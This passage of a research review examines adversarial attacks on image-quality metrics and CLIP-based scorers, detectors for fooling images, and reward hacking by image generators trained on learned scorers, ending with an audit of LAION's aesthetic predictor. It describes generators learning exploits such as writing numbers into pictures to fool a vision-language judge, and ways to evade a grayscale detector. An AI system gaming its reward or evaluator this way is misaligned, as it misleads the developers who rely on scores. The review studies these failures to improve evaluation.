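| FPR | 2.591 | 3.344 | 1.705 |

MANIQA is the most robust metric by average gain, and FPR is by far the least robust. FPR's average gain of 2.591 means that attacked images scored above their originals by, on average, more than two and a half times the original range. FPR estimates the features of the missing undistorted original from the distorted image, and Antsiferova and colleagues suspect that this unusual design makes it fragile.

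MANIQA's first place is misleading because the universal patterns lowered its scores, and those losses offset its gains under other attacks. Someone who wants a higher score would drop an attack that lowers it. Judged by the most effective type of attack on each metric, MANIQA ranks 12th of the 15, and CLIP-IQA, MDTVSFA and RankIQA come first. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to compare an image with descriptions of quality, so being built on CLIP does not by itself make a metric unusually weak. However, the comparison favors metrics whose output has a ceiling, because their scores can't rise as much as FPR's however badly they fail.

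The evidence on whether more accurate metrics are less robust is mixed. Antsiferova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu of metrics that compare a picture with its original, which found that the more accurate learned metrics were less robust than traditional ones. In Antsiferova and colleagues' own benchmark, MDTVSFA was the only metric that combined good overall robustness with high agreement with human ratings. A metric can therefore be both accurate and robust, but this seems to be rare.

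Robust metrics often crop or shrink the image before scoring it. NIMA and RankIQA shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, and MANIQA takes a crop of that size. But cropping doesn't guarantee robustness, since SPAQ also crops to that size and still had an average gain of 0.671. Model size also explains little about robustness, since NIMA and MANIQA are both robust but have 2.2 million and 136 million parameters.

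Nobody rated the attacked pictures. At 10/255, some of them probably look worse than the originals. If so, the metrics' errors are larger than the score gains.

### Newer tests and preference models

A Moscow State University group maintains an online edition of its benchmark (MSU, 2023), which has grown to more than 40 metrics. The group added 23 of them in September 2024, including some that compare a picture with its original. *SEGA* (2025) introduced a black-box attack on no-reference metrics designed to transfer between models, so keeping a metric's weights secret may not protect it. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) benchmarks defenses, which a later section covers.

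Reports of direct pixel attacks on preference models are harder to find. The nearest evidence comes from their base models, where attacks succeed against BLIP and against CLIP models smaller than the one that PickScore and HPSv2 use. Training on human choices is unlikely to have removed the weakness, because annotators compared ordinary generated pictures, not adversarial ones. The size of the effect is still unknown, but a short experiment could measure it by running the ten-step attack on PickScore at 2/255 and comparing the score gain with the usual score gap between two generators.

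An attacker can also corrupt a preference model through its training data. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Illusion* by adding poisoned comparisons.

### One image for many prompts

An image that matches one painting's title well should match other paintings' titles poorly. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that CLIP scores as good matches for many unrelated texts. Their search raises the image's lowest cosine similarity to any text on a list, so an image can't succeed by matching only a few of the texts.

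For the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, the real works had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. Freiberger and colleagues made three fooling images:

- Starting from random pixels and following CLIP's gradient produced an unrecognizable image with a cosine of 0.54 or 0.55 for every title.
- Starting from an existing picture, with a limit of 15/255, produced a picture that still looked natural apart from some odd patterns. Its cosines ranged from 0.45 to 0.49.
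- A black-box search used no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm proposed codes, the decoder of Stable Diffusion turned them into images, and CLIP's scores guided the next proposals. After about 560,000 images, the result had a cosine of about 0.33 for most titles, on a par with the best of the real works.

By the CLIPScore formula, a cosine of 0.54 becomes 1.35, well above the usual range of 0 to 1.

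A repeat of the experiment used 25 categories from the ImageNet dataset, which has 50 validation photographs of each. The image made from random pixels outscored all but one of those 1,250 photographs (99.92%) on their own category names. The altered picture outscored 99.76% of them, and the black-box image outscored 97.92%. On the other 975 categories, which nobody had targeted, the altered picture still outscored 88.6% of the real photographs, and the black-box image outscored 74.0%.

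Other models share this weakness. Similar fooling images scored significantly higher than real photographs on BLIP and on SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. A CLIP model with a different type of image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable, scoring the fooling images about as highly as real photographs.

*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to make such images look better. Its method raises the average cosine over all the texts while penalizing differences between their cosines and pixel values outside a set range. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, it reached an average cosine of about 0.66 for the ten artworks. Chen and colleagues describe the result as visually faithful but report no human ratings. The pixel penalty limits the range of values, not the distance from the original picture, so the score can't be compared fairly with one obtained under a limit of 15/255.

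### Why the gap between images and texts leaves room

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the problem to the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of their shared space. The cosine similarity of a matching image and text only has to be higher than that of mismatched pairs. It doesn't have to approach 1, and good matches typically reach only about 0.3.

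A simplified case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose an attacker targets n texts, and every two of their vectors have the same cosine c. A vector that points in their average direction then has the following cosine with each of them:

cosine = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With ten texts at right angles to one another (c = 0), this comes to 0.32. One vector can therefore match ten unrelated texts about as well as real pictures match their captions. If the texts are somewhat alike, with c = 0.3, the cosine rises to 0.61. It falls slowly as texts are added, to 0.57 for 25 and 0.55 for 100. This fits Freiberger and colleagues' finding that scores declined only gently between 25 and 100 categories.

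If training had brought real pairs to a cosine of 0.9, the same trick would work on ten texts only when their vectors were already very close together (c above 0.79). The calculation shows only that a suitable vector exists, while the attacks show that an image can produce one.

Freiberger and colleagues tested the explanation by shifting all image vectors and all text vectors toward each other, narrowing the gap by an amount chosen to preserve most of CLIP's accuracy. The existing fooling images then outscored only 1.3% to 3.2% of the real photographs. That result overstates the protection, because those images were made for the unshifted model. New images made against the shifted model outscored 38.6% to 63.2% of them, depending on the method. The gap therefore seems to account for much of the weakness, but CLIP can still be fooled after the gap is narrowed this far.

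### Detecting fooling images

Chen and colleagues noticed that fooling images depend heavily on color. Converting them to grayscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images. At those rates, a fooling image with a cosine similarity of 0.66 would drop to about 0.24, while a real match at 0.30 would drop only to about 0.27.

Chen and colleagues' detector scores each image before and after conversion, and flags it if the drop exceeds one threshold and the drop divided by the original score exceeds another. It distinguished altered from unaltered images with 91% accuracy on 25 ImageNet categories. They appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same images, which would make the figure somewhat optimistic. They also warn that the method may not work on attacks that produce scores close to those of ordinary images.

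An attacker could evade the detector by searching only among grayscale images. Converting these to grayscale changes nothing, so the detector would never flag them. They might score lower, because the attacker can adjust only one value per pixel instead of three, but that needs testing. Chen and colleagues argue that evading the detector would reduce the attacker's gain, but they did not run an attack designed to evade it.

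Freiberger and colleagues instead trained an image classifier to recognize the visible traces in their fooling images. It was 99.0% accurate on a test set that was half fooling images. All of those came from the same attack as the training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect attacks that leave different traces.

### Two levels per pixel

An image needs fairly large changes to fool the model on many prompts. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results when they limited the change to 10/255 or less. A much smaller change is enough to move one image's score for a single prompt.

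In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) tested this on image editing, where developers commonly use CLIP to evaluate results. An editing model receives a photograph and a description of how it should look after editing, and CLIP measures how well the result fits the description. They scored the outputs of Imagic, a strong editing model, along with the unedited photographs and images of pure noise. They then attacked each image with a limit of 2/255, lowering the scores of Imagic's outputs and raising those of the unedited photographs and noise.

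| Image | CLIP cosine before attack | CLIP cosine after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Imagic's output | 0.3031 | 0.2053 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.2740 | 0.3547 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 |

The attack reversed the ranking and put Imagic last. The perturbed but unedited photographs even beat Imagic's unattacked outputs. Those outputs had scored 0.029 higher than the unedited photographs, but the perturbation raised the photographs' score by 0.081. Noise beat the unattacked outputs by only 0.0006, effectively a tie, but even a tie is a bad result for a measure of editing quality. On a benchmark, a developer could add an invisible pattern to the original photographs, submit them, and outscore a model that edited them.

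### CLIP's preference for noise

Ganz and Elad also found a weakness in ordinary CLIP that appears without an attack. When they blended Imagic's outputs with increasing amounts of random noise, CLIP gave the noisy versions higher scores than the clean ones, up to a noise share of about 45%. That figure assumes their weight λ is the share of noise. Their printed formula makes λ the share of the image, but they use the score at λ = 0 as the baseline and describe noise as increasing from there.

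A picture that is nearly half static is clearly worse than a clean one. CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt, though, and a person might say that a noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog. That would justify an equal score but not a higher one. Developers who use CLIPScore as a general measure of quality therefore risk rewarding noise. It is unknown whether PickScore or HPSv2 inherited this bias. Their annotators must often have rejected noisy pictures, and training on those choices could have removed it.

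### Is the target in the picture?

In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether attacks on CLIP add faint but real traces of what the text describes, which would make the higher score partly deserved. They attacked ImageNet photographs so that CLIP would match them with the name of a different category, then ran the results through an independent, conventional image classifier with 1,000 categories.

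The judge's score for the target category could rise just because the attack disturbed the picture. Yang and Zhou therefore subtracted the average change in its scores for 16 other random categories. For comparison, they blended photographs half and half with real pictures of the target, which raised this corrected measure by 5.37.

With ordinary CLIP and a limit of 16/255, the attacked images reached an average cosine similarity of 0.478 with the target text, but the corrected measure rose by only 0.61. The target was among the classifier's top five predictions for three of 300 images. Even at 64/255, which changes a picture drastically, the measure rose by 0.79 and the target was in the top five for four images. A stronger attack raised the cosine similarity to 0.63 but produced no more evidence of the target.

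Within ordinary CLIP, the amount an image's cosine similarity rose also had no detectable correlation with the evidence the classifier found (−0.04 to 0.00). Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't pick out the attacked images in which the target is most visible.

The attack behaved differently on CLIP models trained to resist perturbations. At 64/255, attacks on the best of these models placed the target among the classifier's top five predictions for 29% of images, though the average cosine was only 0.32. Ordinary CLIP thus gave higher scores to images with less of the target in them. The classifier was also a neural network, so these results don't establish what people would see.

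### Resizing, compression and generators

An attack proves that a scorer can fail on some image, but its practical importance depends partly on whether the adversarial pattern survives ordinary handling. Websites shrink and compress images, and compression discards fine patterns first. Antsiferova and colleagues report from preliminary tests that compression weakens attacks in proportion to how heavily the image is compressed, but is unlikely to cancel them completely for a very vulnerable metric.

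Their results also hint that resolution matters. They trained the universal patterns on small images. At the middle of three strengths, an optimized pattern lowered the scores of one of the 15 metrics on the competition images, but seven on the high-definition video. The video's frames closely resemble one another, so its content could also explain the difference. The CLIP fooling images have a similar limitation, since their effect comes from the whole picture and weakens when part of it is cropped or covered.

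Resizing and compression may not stop an attacker who plans for them. Shrinking an image is a simple calculation, so an attacker who knows the final size can include that step when computing the gradient. To measure the remaining protection, an experimenter would have to compare attacks made with and without knowledge of the resizing and compression.

For developers who train generators, the more important unknown is whether a generator, which can't set each pixel separately, would ever produce such patterns. Freiberger and colleagues made their black-box images with Stable Diffusion's own decoder, so the decoder can produce images that fool CLIP. But the evolutionary search chose the decoder's input codes, and the part of Stable Diffusion that normally supplies them may never produce similar ones. The black-box images also scored much lower than those made by adjusting pixels directly, which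 suggests that the decoder can't produce the most effective patterns. Training could still lead a generator to produce the weaker ones, or visible exploits that pixel attacks aren't designed to find.

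## What image generators learn when a scorer is their reward

Training runs show which exploits a generator actually learns when a high score is its reward.

### Two training routes

Developers usually start from a trained generator and adjust it in one of two ways. If they have the scorer's weights, they can follow the scorer's gradient. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called DRaFT. Like Reward Feedback Learning, DRaFT sends the gradient back through the scorer into the generator, but it scores the finished picture instead of a prediction made partway through generation.

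Each image takes 50 denoising steps. Backpropagating through all of them produced extremely large gradients, and DRaFT reached higher HPSv2 scores when it backpropagated through only the last few. Those updates still change the whole image, because the model uses the same weights at every step.

Reinforcement learning uses only the scores of finished pictures. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called DDPO. Every denoising step is partly random, and DDPO can calculate how likely the generator was to take the step it took. It generates 256 pictures, compares each score with the usual score for that prompt, and changes the weights in the direction

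(score relative to the prompt's usual score) × gradient of log(probability of the steps taken)

Training makes steps more likely if they led to above-average pictures and less likely if they led to below-average ones. The reward can be anything that returns a number, including a model whose weights are secret. But training is slower without the reward's gradient. Clark and colleagues raised scores from the LAION predictor more than 200 times faster with DRaFT, which uses the gradient, than with DDPO.

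### Early signs in 2023

Black and colleagues used their method, DDPO, to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the LAION predictor's score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The generator switched from realistic pictures to artistic drawings. According to Clark and colleagues, DDPO reached an average score of 7.4 after the predictor had scored 50,000 pictures, and very few images in LAION's collection score that high.

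The drawings fit a known bias. While preparing data for HPSv3, Ma and colleagues found that the open-source predictor strongly favors oil paintings. A drawing of a wolf is still a fair response to the prompt "wolf", so the change in style alone is not reward hacking.

With longer training, the pictures broke down. Black and colleagues took their sample pictures from the last version of each generator before it began to deteriorate, judging that point by eye. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) also trained on the LAION predictor and sampled DDPO and DRaFT just before they collapsed. The pictures in such papers therefore make training look safer than it is.

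Black and colleagues found a clearer exploit with a different reward. They had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each picture, and rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

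Printed text also raised LLaVA's scores in the FRAME study, where the researchers added it by hand. In this run, the generator learned the exploit on its own, and the text raised scores even when it was misspelled.

DRaFT's pictures also improved at first, but then the generator began to produce nearly the same high-scoring image for every prompt. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the aesthetic predictor during training did not prevent this.

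Training on the preference model HPSv2 made the pictures more colorful and less like photographs, and raised their average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354. Training on PickScore, another preference model, raised the HPSv2 score only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. The rest of the gain could come from HPSv2's errors, or from real preferences that PickScore doesn't capture.

Some of the improvement from training on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor was real. The trained generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. But the trained generator also sometimes added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

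Clark and colleagues also rewarded a generator for misleading an image classifier. Given prompts such as "mouse", it had to draw pictures that the classifier would label as cats. The generator kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. This exploit was plainly visible, unlike the pixel patterns from an adversarial attack.

The best remedy Clark and colleagues found was to undo part of the training. DRaFT stores what it learns in a small set of extra weights, so a developer can multiply these by a number below 1 to move the generator back toward the original. In tests on generators trained to score well on HPSv2, with PickScore as a check, this worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

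### Four rewards for Janus-Pro

The most detailed study of these failures is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each version was the starting point for four runs, with these rewards:

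- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO combined

The runs lasted about 3,000 steps. Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores, including some that no run used as a reward. They plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run on the smaller model because its scores collapsed soon afterward.

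Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION scores but lowered those from Grounding DINO and ORM. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered the scores from HPSv2, the LAION predictor and DeQA, a metric of technical quality. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

A generator can trade beauty for prompt fit without exploiting the scorer, so Hong and colleagues go too far in treating these mismatches as direct evidence of reward hacking. PickScore is more informative because it is built much like HPSv2, yet its scores did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

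The pictures are better evidence. The HPSv2 run produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, and adding Grounding DINO didn't fix this. In the saturation test described earlier, HPSv2 also scored most photographs higher when their saturation was increased, so the generator learned an exploit that a controlled edit had already revealed.

Using Grounding DINO and ORM as rewards led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect from training on GenEval, an automatic check of objects and their attributes. Backgrounds became simpler or disappeared, sometimes very early in training. If a detector checks only for a cow, including a field around the cow does not earn a higher score.

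### Artifacts under every reward

All four runs on Janus-Pro produced pictures with broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal form of reward hacking.

It is less clear that training caused the artifacts, because a small generator makes many of them anyway. EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model to rate how faithful pictures are to reality, gave the 1-billion-parameter model 0.764 before training and ratings from 0.756 to 0.784 afterward. On this measure, the rewards mostly failed to remove artifacts, which is less serious than teaching the generator to make them.

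To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. A scorer got one point for rating the artifact-free picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Intact picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
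| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. HPSv2 and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the LAION predictor and MANIQA gave the flawed picture the higher score slightly more often than chance would explain. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the intact picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290.

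Grounding DINO and ORM fail differently. They gave both pictures the same score on more than 70% of the pairs, which can happen because two toasters with different defects both count as a toaster. When the scores differed, the intact picture scored higher about three times in four.

MANIQA came last even though it had the smallest average gain in Antsiferova and colleagues' attacks. Resistance to pixel attacks evidently doesn't help a metric detect errors such as a third arm.

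The two pictures in a pair can also differ in color and composition, so the test doesn't isolate the artifact's effect. This matters most for the LAION predictor and MANIQA, which may have been responding to something else in the flawed pictures. A cleaner test would add a defect to a finished picture and change nothing else.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is a second reward that looks only for artifacts. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether a picture contains any, and compute

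ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

The question was improved using about 200 labeled pictures, without retraining the model that answers it. In each round, a language model studied the pictures that had been misjudged with the current question and rewrote the question. The procedure kept the versions that best separated flawed pictures from intact ones. The first version asked only about artifacts that look unrealistic. One of the final versions lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

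ArtifactReward reached 80% accuracy on the 202 pairs. The paper doesn't say whether the pictures used to refine the question were kept out of this test, so the figure may be too high.

Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards produced pictures with fewer visible artifacts and more natural colors. It also raised EvalAlign's rating of the smaller HPSv2-trained model from 0.757 to 0.930. But EvalAlign and ArtifactReward both rely on vision-language models, which may overlook the same defects, and the paper reports no human ratings of the trained generators. A generator might also learn to make its mistakes look deliberate, exploiting the instruction to disregard artistic style.

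### A benchmark that rates the hacked generator higher

The oversaturated pictures did surprisingly well on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture, and the benchmark combines its ratings as

overall = 0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetics

| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
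|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

HPSv2 training raised the smaller model's overall rating by 0.080. Consistency contributed 0.038 of that, aesthetics 0.023 and realism 0.019. For the larger model, better aesthetics added 0.010, but worse consistency and realism subtracted 0.027.

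Part of the smaller model's gain is probably real. The model was so weak that every reward Hong and colleagues tried raised its WISE rating. HPSv2 also takes the prompt into account, so the generator could have learned to draw more of what people asked for while also learning garish colors. The larger model had less room to improve, so the damage outweighed the benefit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports two other automatic benchmarks in its supplement, and the larger model also scored lower on both after HPSv2 training.

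The rest of the gain may come from the judge. GPT-4o is also a model, and it may share HPSv2's bias toward vivid pictures. Its aesthetics rating rose sharply for both model sizes, though the researchers found the colors unrealistic, and for the smaller model even its realism rating rose. Human ratings of the same pictures would show how much of the gain came from better pictures.

Combining rewards also improved results on WISE. The larger model scored 0.516 with HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together, compared with 0.451 and 0.469 with each alone. But the images were still oversaturated and still had artifacts, and on EvalAlign the combination did no better than Grounding DINO alone. One reward can limit the damage caused by optimizing the other only if it detects that damage, and neither reliably detects duplicated limbs.

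### How small score gaps become large updates

The way training uses scores can make a scorer's errors worse. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for image generators, makes a group of pictures for each prompt and converts every score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose three pictures score 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302. Subtracting the average, 0.301, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0008, gives advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages. A gap that is mostly scorer error therefore changes the generator as much as a large difference in quality would.

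Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion v1.4, with groups of eight pictures. When HPSv2 was the reward, its score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated around step 160. When the reward was UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark, much as they had with the inpainting models trained on PickScore.

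The Pref-GRPO method replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language judge compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight pictures in the group, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step, up from 3.

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, whether they are scores or win rates. The wider spread of win rates therefore can't explain why they help, though Wang and colleagues give it as one reason. If the judge ranked the three pictures above in the same order, their win rates would be 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages would again be −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

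Win rates limit the reward for an extreme score. If one picture in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.6. With win rates from a judge that ranks all eight consistently, the top picture's advantage is always about 1.5, even if an exploit gives it an enormous score.

Wang and colleagues tested win rates without the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The dark drift largely disappeared in their sample pictures, but the average on UniGenBench, their benchmark of prompt fit, rose only from 63.6 to 64.3, compared with 69.5 for full Pref-GRPO. Most of the improvement in prompt fit therefore came from the judge, and the evidence that win rates prevent hacking is a visual comparison of pictures.

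The same experiments show that checking one scorer with another can be misleading. Training on HPSv2 slightly raised FLUX.1-dev's PickScore (22.42 to 22.62), ImageReward (1.27 to 1.34) and LAION scores (6.13 to 6.20). But its UniGenBench average fell from 61.3 to 58.8. UniGenBench also relies on a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but uses it to answer narrow questions about whether a picture meets each requirement in the prompt. On 400 such questions, Gemini's answers matched the majority of five people 83% of the time.

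A developer who checked only the other scorers would have seen nothing wrong. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) used ImageReward in this way to evaluate generators trained on PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor. Rising ImageReward scores can't rule out reward hacking, although falling ones would have been a useful warning.

Wang and colleagues also added CLIP's score to HPSv2's. This raised the UniGenBench average to 61.8, slightly above the untrained generator's, but the pictures still showed some signs of hacking.

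### Whether better scorers end reward hacking

A more accurate scorer should leave fewer errors to exploit. Ma and colleagues tested this by training four copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 300 iterations each, using a different scorer as the reward for each copy: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3. They trained with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for diffusion models.

Ma and colleagues report that training with any of the four scorers made the pictures more attractive. HPSv3 gave the most natural colors and lighting, with fewer artifacts. The generator trained with HPSv2 often added meaningless accessories, objects the prompt didn't mention, and decorative spots of light. They describe these additions as reward hacking and say that HPSv3 leads to much less of it.

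HPSv3's developers ran the comparison themselves, judging the generators by eye from selected pictures. They also stopped all four runs after 300 iterations, so one scorer could look safer than another because it changes a generator more slowly, even if it is no harder to exploit.

*Explicit Critic Guidance* found that KL penalties mostly delayed reward hacking. Runs with a penalty showed less hacking at first, but when they reached the same reward as runs without one, their pictures had similar faults.

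HPSv3 has been exploited too. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture optimized for HPSv3 that scores highly and looks polished but gets structure and details of the prompt wrong. This fits HPSv3's tendency to choose a clean, cheerful picture even when the prompt asks for something else. A single example doesn't show how often this happens in training.

*NormGuard* (2026) lists excessive sharpening, color bias and unnatural lighting as known results of training on PickScore or HPS, and *PAST* (2026) calls reward hacking an unresolved problem for image generators. The available evidence suggests that a better scorer reduces hacking over a short training run, but nobody has shown that it prevents hacking over a long one.

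Testing that would require extending Ma and colleagues' four runs well past 300 iterations and regularly asking people to compare the new pictures with the original generator's. If HPSv3 only delays the problem, human ratings under HPSv3 should also peak and then fall, but at a later iteration or after a larger improvement. Counting artifacts at the same intervals would show whether the generators learn to produce defects or keep the ones they started with.

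## Scorers in deployment: data filters, video codecs and benchmarks

Two learned scorers have been in use for years, long enough for their faults to have practical effects. LAION's aesthetic predictor selected training pictures for image generators, and VMAF, a quality metric from Netflix, guides decisions about video compression. Encoder developers added a trick to their software that raises VMAF scores.

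### What a cutoff of 6.5 keeps

Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, the roughly 1.2 billion images with English captions that the predictor scored 4.5 or higher. They asked which words become more or less common in the captions when the cutoff rises to 6.5, a level that researchers commonly treat as the mark of a high-quality image. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

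PMI(word) = log(share of captions with the word at 6.5 or higher / share in the whole dataset)

A value of zero means that raising the cutoff makes no difference. Among the identity terms searched, "woman" and "women" had the highest value and appeared in 15,706 captions of the stricter set, about 2.5% of the total. Terms for men and for LGBTQ people became rarer. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians became more common, while mentions of Jews and Muslims became less common. The stricter set has only 20 captions containing "lesbian", nine containing "transgender" and none containing "non-binary".

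These figures show what the filter does to the dataset, which matters to anyone who trains on it. They are weaker evidence about what the predictor responds to, because captions often omit what their writers take for granted. Taylor and colleagues raise this problem with captions for images of white people. Their search for "white" would also match white walls and white dresses, so its 9,617 hits are poor evidence about race.

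The word "woman" may also be common in the titles of paintings and portrait photographs, which could score well for other reasons. Abdel Magid and colleagues' noise experiments give slight evidence that depicting a woman itself raises the score, because raising the LAION score turned men into women more often than the control did.

The sources of the pictures change too. The 25 most common websites supply 36% of the images in the larger set (4.5) and 52% in the smaller one (6.5). Online shops and stock agencies lead the larger set, while sites for independent artists and photographers, such as DeviantArt and 500px, become prominent in the smaller one. This change in websites may explain some of the shift in caption words.

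### Scoring 330,000 artworks

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. The table shows ten of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or higher | 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
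| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
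| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor judges art by white Western taste, noting that no African, Native American, Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian work reached 6.5. The table supports a different reading at least as well. Greek and Roman art, the foundation of the Western canon, has the lowest median of any department, and European sculpture and decorative arts score almost exactly the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. In the European sculpture department, one image in 37,709 reached the cutoff. At that rate, the African, American and Oceanian department would be expected to have only 0.16 such images, so the fact that it has none is uninformative.

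Much of the gap therefore seems to be between flat pictures and photographs of objects, a possibility Taylor and colleagues also mention. There could also be a bias against non-Western art. The museum's records list each work's medium and culture, so a researcher could test for this by comparing, say, Persian miniatures with European paintings of similar size and date.

Whatever the cause, a developer who filters by this score will discard nearly all of the museum's sculpture, pottery, armor and textiles. The 177 works that pass are 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors, 15 photographs and four other works. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177.

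The predictor also scored some kinds of WikiArt paintings higher than others. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images at 6.5 or higher, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city streets. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures scored that high, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 did.

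Pictures by Cortès and Blanchard also distort the result for cityscapes. If WikiArt lists them all under that genre, they make up 376 of the 539 cityscapes that score 6.5 or higher. Without them, the share of cityscapes scoring that high falls from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

A preference for flat pictures of recognizable scenes and people fits the predictor's scores better than photorealism, which Taylor and colleagues suggest is the best description of what it measures. The museum's photographs have a lower median score than its European paintings, woodblock prints are not photorealistic, and HPSv3's developers found that the predictor strongly favors oil paintings.

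### Whose taste the predictor learned

The second half of the audit traced the predictor's ratings to photo-contest voters and two small groups of AI enthusiasts. According to the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the collection of rated AI-generated pictures, its raters were mostly Western developers and hobbyists whose feedback would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". In both that dataset and LAION-Logos, the median image has a single rating, so the predictor's training target was often one person's opinion.

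Schuhmann built the predictor alone and combined the datasets according to his own "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues learned this from a ten-minute video that search engines do not index, which they found after looking through old messages on LAION's public chat server. In the video, Schuhmann asks for volunteers to rebuild the data preparation because he can no longer find his code. He also encourages others to try better models and larger datasets. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

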